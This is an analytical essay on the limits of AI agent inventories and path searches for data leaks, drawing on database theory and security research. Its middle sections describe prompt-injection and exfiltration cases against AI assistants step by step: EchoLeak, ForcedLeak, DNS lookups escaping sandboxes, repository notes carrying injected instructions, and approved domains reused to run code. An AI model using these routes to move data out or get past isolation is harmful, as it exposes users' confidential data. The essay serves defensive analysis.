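SQL, the standard language for querying databases, represents a missing value as NULL. Guagliardo and Libkin (2017), in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, show how a single NULL can produce a false answer. Their database has three book orders and two customers. Customer 1 has paid for order 1, and customer 2 for order 2. A query for customers with no paid order correctly returns nobody. When they replace the order number in customer 2's payment with NULL, the same query returns customer 2, although the database still contains that customer's payment.

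SQL compares the NULL with each order number, and every comparison gives "unknown". The inner query keeps only rows for which the condition is true, so it discards "unknown" along with "false" and returns nothing. NOT EXISTS is then true because the result is empty. *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers* (Libkin, 2015) traces the error to SQL's switch from three truth values inside the condition to two once it has a result, which lets a later "not" turn "unknown" into "true".

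An inventory kept in SQL would have the same problem. If the support agent's row contains "unknown store", a NOT EXISTS query for confidential stores that the agent does not read would return both the Ledger and the Wiki. That result would reassure an auditor, even though the agent might read either store.

Guagliardo and Libkin also measured how often this happens. They took queries with NOT EXISTS from TPC-H, a standard benchmark that models a trading business, and added typical textbook queries because few of the benchmark's own contain a negation. They then randomly replaced between 0.5% and 10% of the values that could be blank with NULL. For each rate they generated 100 databases and ran each query five times. Every query returned false answers, even at the 0.5% rate, and in extreme cases nearly all the answers were false. These are minimum figures, because the checking programs could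 miss some false answers. The results don't show how often SQL queries in general go wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose queries with negation, which are prone to this problem. Those queries are still a fair comparison here, because "no dangerous path" also involves negation.

The same article describes a corrected query for finding items that are in one list but not in another. It returns an item only if the item is certainly in the first list and could not match anything in the second, so it treats a blank as a possible match. In the inventory, the "unknown store" row could match the Wiki, so the corrected query would no longer return the Wiki as a store that the support agent doesn't read.

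For half of the test queries, the repair added only 1% to 4% to the running time. Some corrected queries ran more than a thousand times faster than the originals, because the database could detect early that there were no correct answers, while the original queries spent their time collecting false ones. The slowest group ran at about half the original speed on a one-gigabyte database and about a quarter on a ten-gigabyte one. The method can in principle miss certain answers, but in the tests where the researchers could check this, it missed none that the original queries had found.

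This helps when an inventory has blanks, but not when it is missing whole rows, because the corrected query still assumes that the table has a row for every connection. Libkin considers a similar method, which sorts answers into true, false and unknown, when rows may be missing. Since somebody could always add the row in question, the method can never call a plain fact false and can only answer "unknown" when the row is absent.

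### The cost of computing certain answers

With enough computing power, a database could work out the certain answers exactly, but for many questions nobody knows a fast way to do it. Libkin shows this for blanks under the closed-world assumption. Any network of points and lines can be stored by giving each point a blank and recording each line as the pair of blanks at its two ends. Suppose someone then asks whether some pair contains the same value twice or at least four different values occur. Filling in the blanks amounts to colouring the points, so "yes" is certain exactly when nobody can colour the network with three colours so that the ends of every line differ. A database that always returned the certain answers would therefore have to solve the classic hard problem of deciding whether three colours are enough for any given network. The number of colourings grows exponentially with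 the number of points, and all known methods can become impractically slow on large networks.

Deciding whether an answer is certain is harder under the open-world assumption. Console and colleagues cite a proof that, for some fixed queries in the standard logic of databases, no program can always decide this. *Queries with Guarded Negation* (Bárány, ten Cate and Otto, 2012) shows that programs can decide it if every negative condition concerns values that occur together in one record. "Authors who have published nothing with Elsevier" meets this requirement, while "pairs of an author and a book that the author did not publish" does not. Most negation in the standard benchmarks meets it. Even with this restriction, the worst case is as hard as the colouring problem.

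These results explain why ordinary database software doesn't offer certain answers, but path-finding tools could. By the proof above, they need only one more search, on the inventory plus all permitted additions. Blanks are nearly as easy to handle, provided that each one appears in only one row. The tool replaces each blank with every name it might stand for and searches once. If it finds no path, none is possible. Deciding which additions to permit is difficult, and more computing power doesn't help.

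### Is the open-world answer empty by construction?

One objection is that under the open-world assumption, "no path" can never be certain, whatever the inventory contains, because anything might be missing from it. Imieliński and Lipski describe the assumption as meaning, roughly, that the tables can't represent negative information. Reiter called the empty answer to the question about student B counterintuitive.

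Hernich makes the objection precise with a case in which the open-world answer looks wrong. A program copies a table to a new database, and the table has one row, (a, b). Anyone who knows how the copy was made would say that b is the only value paired with a in it. Under the open-world assumption this isn't certain, because the copy could contain other rows that pair a with a different value. Hernich proposes a different set of possible worlds, built in many common cases by combining the smallest tables that satisfy the copying rules. This gives the same answers as the open-world assumption for monotone questions, and answers that are often closer to common sense for negative ones.

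The proposal suits copying because the original table and the copying rules together determine what the copy contains. No such rule links a deployment to its inventory. Hernich's method, if applied to the six recorded edges, would leave the inventory itself as the only possible world and return "no path". That result would still rest on the closed-world assumption, with no new evidence for it.

So the open-world answer is correct, but the objection that it isn't much use is valid. The answer is the same for an inventory that a team checks every morning and one that somebody typed up from memory two years ago. To get a more useful answer, the team has to supply negative facts or show that part of the record is complete. Some database semantics support the second option by treating that part as closed and leaving the rest open.

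If the seven nodes in the finance and support example were the only ones, the team would just have to establish that none of the five connections in the table of unrecorded connections exists. It would then be certain that Ledger data can't reach Outbound through reading and writing by these two agents. Checking five connections would take an afternoon, but establishing that there are only seven nodes is much harder. Marketing's newsletter agent, which reads the Wiki and sends mail, would be an eighth, and none of the five checks would find it.

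## What do agent inventories leave out, and how much?

The security team in the finance and support example missed a connector and marketing's newsletter agent. Gaps like these are common in real companies, but their size is hard to estimate. Most published figures come from companies that sell software for finding the gaps, and few of those figures cover the information a path search needs.

### One company, two counts

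Microsoft's customers can look up their MCP servers in several places, and the counts can differ widely. Trent (2026) reports in *Going Deeper* that a reader named Dean found 122 MCP connections on the Copilot connectors page of his organisation's Microsoft account. Defender and the AI inventory in Microsoft's security dashboard both showed the same five MCP servers.

Both counts can be correct, because they cover different things. The first page lists connectors that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could use. Microsoft turns its own connectors on by default, so a company can have a hundred of them that hardly anyone uses. The dashboard lists servers that Defender has detected and classified. A server a developer set up for a coding assistant on a laptop may be on neither list. Microsoft's network logging covers only remote servers, so it would also miss that server if it runs on the laptop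 itself.

Trent recommends merging four groups: approved Copilot connectors, servers that Defender already knows, servers in the settings files on employees' machines, and remote servers that appear only in network traffic. To avoid counting a server twice, the team identifies remote servers by web address and local ones by the command and package that start them. For a path search, the merged list should keep connectors that are switched on but unused, since an agent could use them later. The list of five omits most of them. This is one reader's account, and Trent gives no figures for other companies, though he says the pattern isn't unique.

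### Agents and AI tools that nobody approved

Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms. It also finds that four in five AI tools run without oversight from the IT department. By contrast, companies had authorised 79% of their online software overall, according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*. The usage figures come from software Reco sells to discover such tools, so they describe Reco's customers, not companies in general. Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, says the data came from large enterprises, so it is unclear how Reco arrived at a figure for small ones.

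Reco's figure of 414 counts unsanctioned tools, including browser extensions as well as MCP servers, so even if it is right, it doesn't measure how many tools are missing from an inventory. "Unsanctioned" means that nobody approved the tool, and a customer could record every tool on Reco's list in its inventory without approving any of them. The tools that can make a path search wrong are the ones nobody has detected, which Reco can't count.

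Surveys point the same way, but vendors also backed the ones available. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. In the past year, 82% had discovered an agent they didn't know about, and 41% said they had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, though the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

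If both percentages cover all the respondents, at least half were confident and had also been surprised. This may not be a contradiction, as the Alliance believes, because finding an unrecorded agent shows that a company has some ability to find them, and a company that never looks will report no surprises. The title is also slightly inaccurate, because the respondents were describing agents they had already found.

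ThreatDown's *74% of organizations exposed to shadow AI* has a more useful design because it compares what companies expected with what they were running. Three-quarters had more AI tools than they expected, and 30% had 16 or more. According to Channel Insider's *ThreatDown Report*, 60% had expected between one and five tools, but only 26% had that many. ThreatDown did the research before launching a detection product, and it doesn't say how many companies took part.

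In another survey, conducted with the vendor Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of organisations keep a real-time registry or inventory of their agents, so most "no dangerous path" results probably rely on a list compiled some time ago. None of these sources estimates what share of a company's agents a typical inventory omits.

### Tools that the record omits or misdescribes

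One way to list an agent's tools without seeing its code is to ask the agent. Michael Samson's *Interrogators* (SANS Institute, 2025) introduces a program that uses a language model to question an agent, first about its general abilities and then about the specific tools behind each one. Samson ran the program 20 times on each of three versions of a deliberately insecure banking agent. The basic version has two tools, and 19 of the 20 runs found both. The other run found neither, which Samson attributes to a temporary error. On a version with no tools, the program never reported any.

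The remaining version also had Gmail tools from an MCP server, and there the program's success depended on the tool:

| Tool | Runs that found it |
|---|---|
| First nine tools discovered | 100% |
| Remove a label from an email | 75% |
| Remove a label from a conversation | 55% |
| Reply to an email | 45% |

Samson attributes the decline to a setting that stopped each interrogation after five iterations, which was too few for a long list of tools. The tool the program found least often can send data out. If the security team had recorded the support agent's tools from a single run like this, the edge to Outbound would probably have been missing, and the search would then have cleared the agent. If each run has a 45% chance of finding the reply tool, five runs will all miss it only about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). When a tool is itself an agent, more runs won't reveal what it connects to, because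 the program doesn't question it. The results also come from one family of test agents, and the program's own author ran the tests.

Tools in the inventory can also have misleading descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.9%, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

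In the largest group of mismatches, 35.4% of the total, the tool does less than its description says, so an inventory copied from the description may contain edges that don't exist. In another 24.8%, or about 470 tools, the main mismatch is side effects that the description doesn't mention. These are 2.5% of all the tools, but that figure is only a rough guide to hidden data flows, because the group includes tools that merely use a lot of disk space and may leave out some tools with hidden uploads. One tool was described as converting a "local" PDF file but uploaded it to an outside service. Another was described as asking the user before placing an order on an exchange, but its code placed the order without asking, so an inventory copied from the description would list a safeguard that doesn't exist.

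A language model made these judgements. Shi and colleagues asked it once whether the description and code agreed and once whether they disagreed, and had it re-evaluate when the two answers conflicted. People then checked 200 tools that the model had flagged and 200 that it had cleared. Eight of the flagged tools had no mismatch, and five of the cleared tools had one. From this, the researchers calculate that the model catches 97.5% of mismatches.

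That figure is too high for the full set of tools. The checker had flagged half the tools in the sample, but in the full set it cleared about 15,100 and flagged only 1,907. If 2.5% of the cleared tools had a mismatch, as in the sample, the checker missed about 380 mismatches and caught around 83%. This estimate depends on five errors, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, a balanced sample can overstate the share of problems a checker catches when most tools have none.

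A scanner may also report nothing because it can't read the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents an audit tool and tests it on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The tool's code scan, which handles only Python, flagged the two Python servers and gave the seven JavaScript servers a score of 0.0. When the tool ran the servers in an isolated environment, it flagged all nine. But the test included no safe servers, and five servers with very different flaws got exactly the same score, so the tool might flag almost anything it runs. The zeros are more useful here because they show that the tool scored code it couldn't read as if it had found no problem, much as a SQL WHERE clause treats an unknown result as false.

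A single missing server can matter a great deal, because it could supply both confidential data and a way to send it out. Reco examined 500 published MCP servers and found that 62% could both read local files and reach the internet. This overlap doesn't seem to be a sign of bad intent, since SC Media reports that 82% had file access and 73% had network access, and chance alone would give about 60% of servers both. Companies may install a safer or riskier selection than the published servers in this sample.

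### A connection that outlasted the contract

The 2025 Salesloft Drift breach shows how a forgotten connection can leak data. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn conversations with visitors into sales leads in Salesforce, where they keep customer records. It gets into a customer's Salesforce account with an access token, which works much like a password. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that attackers got into the development platform of Salesloft, Drift's owner, between March and June and stole the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to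 other systems.

One of the companies affected was SpyCloud, a security firm. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes it as "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift, yet it still had a token to cut off when it learned of the attack. Whether a graph would have included the connection depends on where its edges came from:

| Source of the graph | Edge from Salesforce to Drift? |
|---|---|
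| List of current suppliers | No, because the contract had ended |
| List of agents the company runs | No, because Salesloft runs Drift |
| List of applications with access to Salesforce | Yes |

SpyCloud hasn't published its inventory, which may have included the edge. But a team working from either of the first two lists would have had no reason to look for it. Even the last list would not have shown the route from Salesloft's development platform to the tokens, because that route was inside another company.

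The first public account of the breach was too narrow as well. On 26 August, Larsen and colleagues at Google wrote that Salesloft had indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were not affected. Two days later they reported that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and they told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the attackers also took tokens for other services, including Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Salesloft presumably knew Drift's connections better than any customer did, but it still treated a lack of evidence that the other connections were affected as evidence that they were safe.

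### How quickly a record goes out of date

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed. Compounding the daily rate of change would give a 30-day figure of 35.8%, which is three times too high because the same servers keep changing. The most active 5% produced 61% of the changes.

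This isn't reassuring, because the registry doesn't record what tools do and describes each server in at most 100 characters. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) points out that the registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions either, so a server can change its tools without the registry recording the change.

The tools seem to change much more. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of a set of servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated 22.1%. Over 12 weeks, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an audit by Padilla of 414 servers on the open internet, in which 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

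If servers or tools disappear after the inventory is taken, a path search can only raise false alarms. New servers and tools can make it miss a path, and many servers were added while Bharti tracked the registry, which grew from 3,510 to 18,966 entries.

Re-checking only the servers that have changed most in the past would also miss many changes. Bharti found that re-checking the top 5% would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed. Roughly half of all description changes were on new servers, which have no history to rank. Bharti recommends re-checking a description whenever it changes and periodically re-checking the whole registry. A security team could do the same with each server's tool list, which matters more than the description for finding paths.

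### Connections that come and go

A connection can also be missing because it wasn't active when somebody looked. Takashita, whose checker refused to run on an incomplete map, gives two ways to count the connections between two parts of a system. If Eₜ is the set of connections live at time t, then:

Instantaneous cut at time t = the number of connections in Eₜ that cross between the parts

Temporal cut over a period W = the number of different connections that cross at any time in W

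Takashita illustrates the difference with four nodes, where a defender wants to keep 0 and 1 apart from 2 and 3. At even steps the live connections are 0–1 and 2–3, and at odd steps they are 0–2 and 1–3. A defender who looks only at an even step sees no connection between the two pairs, so they block nothing. But data can go from 0 to 1 at that step and from 1 to 3 at the next. The temporal cut over both steps is two, even though the instantaneous cut at the even step is zero.

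The chance of seeing the crossing connections grows only in proportion to how long the defender watches. If the connections are live at one step in every T, a defender who watches w consecutive steps from a random start sees them with probability w/T, reaching certainty when w = T. If the other side can wait until the defender stops watching and then choose the live step, watching for fewer than T steps gives no protection.

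How much this matters depends on the system. In an artificial network that Takashita designed to rotate its connections, a snapshot showed no crossing connections 93% of the time, although a defender would have had to block 8,192 of them. In recent data from the real internet, there were only 1.5 to 1.6 times as many crossing connections over two years as at one moment. Company deployments are probably closer to the internet than to a network built to make the problem as bad as possible, but some agents load tools only when they need them.

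Takashita asked one commercial coding agent to list every tool available to it in a session. There were 143, of which the agent could see 43 at the start. The other 100 appeared only after it searched for more tools. An inventory taken at the start would have missed 70% of the tools. Because the agent decides when to search, the security team can't know in advance when to take another.

The agent also sorted the tools into ten classes by what they can do, such as writing a file, reaching the network or starting another agent. The 43 tools visible at the start already covered all ten. One of them, a shell that runs whatever commands the agent gives it, covers five classes by itself. When Takashita removed every other tool for each of these five classes in turn, the agent could still do the same thing through the shell. These results come from one session of one agent, which classified the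 tools from their descriptions, and those descriptions can be wrong. The list also leaves out permission checks that might block particular calls.

The number of missing tools is a poor guide to whether a path is missing. The coding agent's starting list omitted 100 tools but no class of effect, while the finance and support inventory omitted only one connection out of seven and missed the leak. Counting classes of effect can mislead too. The class for changing an external service had 12 tools at the start, and the search added 28. A path search depends on which services those tools can change. If one of the 28 could write to a customer's system and none of the 12 could, the starting list would have covered every class of effect but left out the edge to that system.

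## Which paths run through channels that nobody declared?

Suppose the security team deals with every gap described so far. It shuts down the newsletter agent, switches off the search connector, and draws up a complete and correct list of every agent's tools. It then checks the five unrecorded connections that would each complete a path from the Ledger to Outbound. It rules out "finance agent writes to Tickets" because the finance agent has no tool for writing tickets.

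Ledger data can still end up in Tickets. When one of the finance agent's jobs fails, the hosting platform opens a ticket automatically and pastes in the last lines of the agent's log, which happen to include account balances. The support agent reads this ticket like any other:

Ledger → finance agent → run log → Tickets → support agent → Outbound

The path exists even though the list of agents and tools is complete, because data can move through the run log, which nobody declared as a connection. This makes the log an implicit data channel.

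### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a program from passing on the data it receives. A customer gives confidential data to a service somebody else wrote, and wants the service to return its results to the customer and tell nobody else. Ordinary access controls limit what the service can read, while confinement limits what it can do with data it was allowed to read, which is also the worry about the finance agent. Lampson points out that when a service does its job badly, the wrong results are evidence of the failure, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

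Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three classes:

- **Storage channels** are places the service can write to and another program can read, such as a temporary file.
- **Legitimate channels** have a proper purpose, but the service can hide data in them. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, since its owner has to get a copy.
- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information. A service can vary how hard it works the computer, for instance, and another program can measure the slowdown.

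(Many later writers use "covert channel" for storage channels too.)

One storage channel uses file locks, which some systems use to stop programs from opening a file for reading and writing at the same time. An agent that may only read a file can then signal to another program by opening and closing it, because the other program can test whether the file is in use. The declared graph has a read edge from the store to the agent, but the lock sends data in the opposite direction.

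Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, where the confined program calls no other program. That would stop leaks, but an agent that can't call anything isn't much use. Under a weaker rule, any program that a confined program calls must be trusted or confined. The company would then have to examine the platform's error reporter before relying on its list of the finance agent's tools.

The underlying system must be trusted, and it deserves that trust only if it blocks every channel it provides. Lampson thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. In the rest of the note, he openly assumes, for the sake of argument, that his examples are a sufficient list. This is the closed-world assumption again, applied to kinds of channel instead of individual connections.

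According to Purdue University lecture slides on a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but closing covert channels carries an unreasonable performance penalty. This is a reason to treat the classes differently.

### The channels that matter for agents

Lampson's classes fit the channels around agents fairly well:

| Channel | How data gets across | Class |
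|---|---|---|
| Shared memory or search index | One agent saves a note, and another finds it in a search | Storage |
| Logs and tickets | A platform records what one agent did, and another agent reads the record | Storage |
| Subprocesses | A tool starts another program and hands it data | Storage |
| Content fetched on display | An application requests an image whose address contains data | Legitimate |
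| Trusted domains that change hands | An agent contacts an approved address that now has a different owner | Legitimate |
| Name lookups | A program looks up a web address that contains data | Legitimate |

The model's context, the text it can read while working, is also a channel. If one tool returns a customer's record, the model can copy part of it into a call to another tool, even though no code connects the two. The finance and support graph already allows for this because it represents each agent as a single node, through which anything the agent reads can reach anything it writes. A graph with a separate node for each tool needs explicit connections between the tools.

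In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about the security of OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own machines. In a case they reconstructed from one post, a user asks the agent to debug a project. The agent opens configuration files that contain passwords, which can then appear in its reply. The researchers conclude that failures often arise where files, memory, tools and the model's context meet. They didn't confirm that each reported problem was exploitable, and the study doesn't measure how often each channel leaks.

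Data can also move between tools without entering the model's context, as the news tool's access token does in *ACaM*. In a longer chain in that paper, one tool writes the shared memory to a log and another uploads the log to an outside debugging service, so someone watching everything the model reads and writes would never see the secret. The same researchers built a working attack on a real multi-agent system, in which text planted by an outsider spread to all the agents through their shared state and reached the final verdict.

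### EchoLeak: an exit through the screen

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on it that the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft in early 2025. A graph drawn from Copilot's functions would have had edges from incoming mail and the employee's files to Copilot, and from Copilot to the employee's screen. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the graph would have had no path out of the company.

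The missing edge led out of the application that displayed Copilot's answers. When an answer contained an image, the application fetched it automatically, which sent the image's address to the server. An attacker's email could get Copilot to put confidential text in that address, and the text then left the company as soon as the answer appeared, without the employee clicking anything.

Microsoft had guarded against this by allowing images only from approved domains. But one of the approved domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The full path was therefore:

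Employee's files → Copilot → displayed answer → Teams service → attacker's server

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it. Customers didn't have to do anything, so a customer's inventory could have been identical in January and June. A search could have found no dangerous path both times, even though this one was open in January.

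### ForcedLeak: an exit through an expired domain

The security company Noma found a different kind of missing edge in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could put instructions into a company's public web form for sales enquiries, and Agentforce would follow them when it processed the enquiry. A carefully built graph would already include this entry point, since the form exists to let strangers write to the database.

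The way out was harder to spot. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce had let one of its trusted domains expire, so an attacker could have registered it and received customer data there. A graph might well have shown an edge from the agent to that domain but marked the domain as Salesforce's own, with no edge to its next owner. Noma told Salesforce Ben that an expired domain "retains its trusted status" under malicious control. The lapsed registration opened this path without any change to the company's agents, tools or permissions.

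Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, which closes the route Noma found. The fix still depends on every listed address belonging to the owner Salesforce thinks it does.

Leaks of this type were still possible after both companies' 2025 fixes. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) records that Capsule Security later found ways to extract company data through public forms in Agentforce and in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Both companies issued patches.

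Approved domains caused another security problem in October 2026. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that the firm Parameter Labs found on ChatGPT's previews of small web pages. The previews ran in a restricted frame, but a maths keyboard component let code in the frame affect the page around it. ChatGPT allowed scripts from only a few domains, but one was YouTube, and a YouTube service could return an attacker's code in a form that the browser would run. The attacker could then extract private data through an image request, much as in EchoLeak. OpenAI has fixed the vulnerability.

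These cases suggest drawing an approved domain more cautiously, with edges to its owner and to anything its services will fetch or repeat for a stranger.

### Sealed environments with a way out

Agents often run code in an environment that is supposed to have no outside connection. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a way to get data out of ChatGPT's environment. OpenAI had described it as unable to make direct outbound requests, and the researchers' ordinary attempts to reach the internet failed. But programs inside it could still look up domain names. A lookup can travel through a chain of servers to one that the domain's owner controls, so a program can send data to that owner by encoding it in the name it looks up.

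The declared graph would have shown no edge leaving the code environment, so it would have missed the path that ran from there through the name-lookup system to the attacker.

A second safeguard failed for the same reason. ChatGPT normally asks users for approval before a customised version sends their data to an outside service. The model operated on the assumption that the code environment couldn't send anything, so it didn't treat the lookups as a transfer, and users got no approval request. In a demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results and asked whether the data had gone anywhere. ChatGPT answered that it had not, while the researchers' server was receiving the patient's name and the medical assessment. A company that counted the sealed environment and the approval step as independent defences would have been wrong, because both failed through the same undeclared channel. OpenAI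 had already identified the underlying problem itself and finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026.

Amazon had the same gap in Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. BeyondTrust (2026) found that the service's sandbox mode, which Amazon had advertised as "complete isolation with no external access", still allowed public name lookups. BeyondTrust has since confirmed that data can no longer leave this way. An engineer writing on haitmg.pl tested the service in April 2026 and also found sandbox mode tightened, but the same method still worked in a mode that uses the customer's private network, unless the customer added a firewall for name lookups. Whether a customer is protected therefore depends on a setting that an agent inventory may well leave out.

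Check Point later found a storage channel of the kind Lampson described in ChatGPT. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that code environments belonging to different accounts couldn't communicate directly, but all of them could install software from one internal repository. They could also attach notes to items in the repository and read each other's notes. In the demonstration, the researchers used these notes to pass instructions to a victim's session and collect the victim's email. OpenAI has closed this path. It worked like the route through the Wiki in the finance and support example, but few people would think to list a software repository's notes as a data store.

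A team that tests agents could make a similar mistake about its own set-up. Suppose the testers tell an agent that it is attacking simulated systems, but a misconfiguration has connected the test environment to the internet. The testers leave this edge out of the inventory because they believe the connection does not exist, and they have written the agent's instructions on that basis. If they also recorded that belief, the inventory would contain a false entry rather than a gap, and a search for dangerous paths would rely on it.

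### When a tool learns a new kind of edge

Some Windows networks had dangerous paths for years before a search tool could show them. Many companies run a service that issues digital certificates, which employees can use to log in. *Certified Pre-Owned* (2021), by Will Schroeder and Lee Christensen of SpecterOps, showed that common mistakes in setting up this service let an ordinary employee obtain a certificate in an administrator's name. SpecterOps's search tool, BloodHound, began showing these routes as edges in its graph only in early 2024.

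A company that had made such a mistake and ran BloodHound in 2022 could have had a perfect record of its users, groups and permissions, and the search could still have found no path from an ordinary account to an administrator. Two years later, the same search on the same network would have found one. Adding more records in 2022 wouldn't have helped, because the graph had no type of edge for certificates yet.

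BloodHound had no edges for Microsoft's agent identities until its extension appeared in July 2026, so customers could already have had attack paths that it didn't show. Microsoft's system can create many agent identities from one blueprint, and Kohler warns that an attacker who takes over the blueprint may inherit all of them. A public agent can also give anonymous visitors a route to systems that normally require a login. Kohler says such paths come from several valid settings, often managed by different teams.

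Checks on individual actions have the same limit. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, describe a gate that checks whether the facts behind an agent's proposed database change still hold. Their prototype stopped every error they injected in 28 test histories, but they note that a gate misses any dependency that its rules don't represent.

### Does a cautious graph connect everything?

If a channel can exist between any two nodes, a cautious analyst might have to draw all of them, and then every node can reach every other. In the finance and support example, that would mean drawing all 42 possible edges among the seven nodes, including one straight from the Ledger to Outbound. The search would then report a dangerous path for this company and every other, so the result would be useless for making decisions.

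There is some evidence that crude extra edges do harm. *ACaM* tested Pysa, an existing program that traces data through code, on agents with planted leaks. Adding a simple stand-in for the language model, which assumed that whatever goes into the model can come out of it, lowered Pysa's score for reconstructing the leaks from 0.342 to 0.225 out of 1. *ACaM* attributes the drop to noise that the analysis couldn't resolve. The score measures how well a program describes a leak, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the extra edges caused.

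*ACaM* also makes a cautious assumption, treating every tool the model can call as a possible recipient of any tool output that has entered the model's context. The difference is that it tracks secrets separately from untrusted text, and it counts the model as having received a secret only if a tool returns that secret to it. The analysis therefore doesn't treat a password that a tool uses internally as spreading to other tools through the model.

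On the 43 unmodified agents, this produced 1,692 verified paths by which untrusted text could reach a model through a tool, or about 39 per agent. For this type of attack, the objection is close to the truth. An agent that reads web pages or incoming mail is exposed to whatever strangers write there, and a graph that omitted this exposure would be wrong. But the analysis found only 16 paths that exposed secrets or credentials, so at least 27 of the 43 agents had none. A cautious assumption about the model's context therefore did not connect every secret to an exit.

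People checked the 16 paths by hand, but a language model checked the 1,692, and it accepted over 98% of the candidates in each of the two severity grades below critical. Two agents accounted for 85% of its rejections. The largest group of false alarms came from files that the analysis treated as open to outsiders, although only the developers could write to them. If an attacker gained access to the same machine, some of those false alarms would become real paths. Credentials are also easier to track than most business data, because code often gives them recognisable names. A company that wanted to track its accounts in the same way would probably have to label them itself.

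The finance and support team can add edges in a similar way, starting from mechanisms that are known to carry data. A storage channel needs something that writes and something that reads. Both agents write to the run log. If its only reader is the error reporter, which writes to Tickets, adding these edges reveals the path from the start of this section. If the team then stops the error reporter from copying log lines into tickets, the search again finds no dangerous path. The team would also need to know whether the finance agent's answers appear in an application that loads outside images, since that would give the agent its own path to Outbound. The answers to these two questions can differ between companies, whereas drawing all 42 edges would give every company the same result.

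This approach finds only mechanisms that somebody has already thought of. It can still help, because several of the leaks above used old mechanisms. Security engineers had known for decades that name lookups can carry data, and Lampson described shared storage as a channel in 1973.

Covert channels in Lampson's narrow sense are harder to handle. Any two agents on the same computer can affect each other's speed, so drawing an edge for each such effect would connect almost everything. An agent doing its normal work is very unlikely to encode the accounts in its processor use, so a team that is worried only about accidental leaks can reasonably omit these edges. It can't omit them if it is also worried about attackers, because injected instructions might make an agent send data this way on purpose.

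Lampson suggests limiting how much data such channels can carry, as an easier alternative to blocking them. How well this works depends on the size of the secret. If a channel can carry ten bits each time an agent runs, copying a one-megabyte ledger takes 800,000 runs, but a 16-character password, at eight bits per character, takes only 13.

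## Can part of the deployment be treated as fully known?

On its own, the open-world assumption never allows the conclusion "no", while the closed-world assumption allows it whenever a record is missing. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, consider both too extreme and describe intermediate settings that treat some parts of a record as complete and leave the rest open. Such a setting suits the company with the finance and support agents because it knows some of its systems much better than others. It can read the finance agent's source code, for instance, but doesn't know who has connected what to the Wiki.

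### Local closed worlds

*Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, Golden and Weld, 1997) gives programs that plan and carry out tasks a middle ground between assuming that anything unrecorded doesn't exist and treating it all as unknown. The paper's own program worked on a Unix computer and had records of only some of its files, so it couldn't assume that an unrecorded file didn't exist. But if it treated everything unrecorded as unknown, it couldn't determine when it had found every file of a type the user wanted it to act on, and it wasted time looking up information it already had.

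The researchers therefore let the program store statements about where its knowledge was complete, such as this one, in which LCW stands for "local closed world":

LCW(PostScript(x) ∧ In(x, /tex))

Under a local closed-world assumption, a program can treat its list of PostScript files in the directory /tex as complete. It can then conclude that any file not on the list isn't a PostScript file in that directory, while files elsewhere stay unknown. In experiments, this made the program substantially faster because it stopped collecting information it already had. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, by Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, later gave a more general method that still runs in reasonable time.

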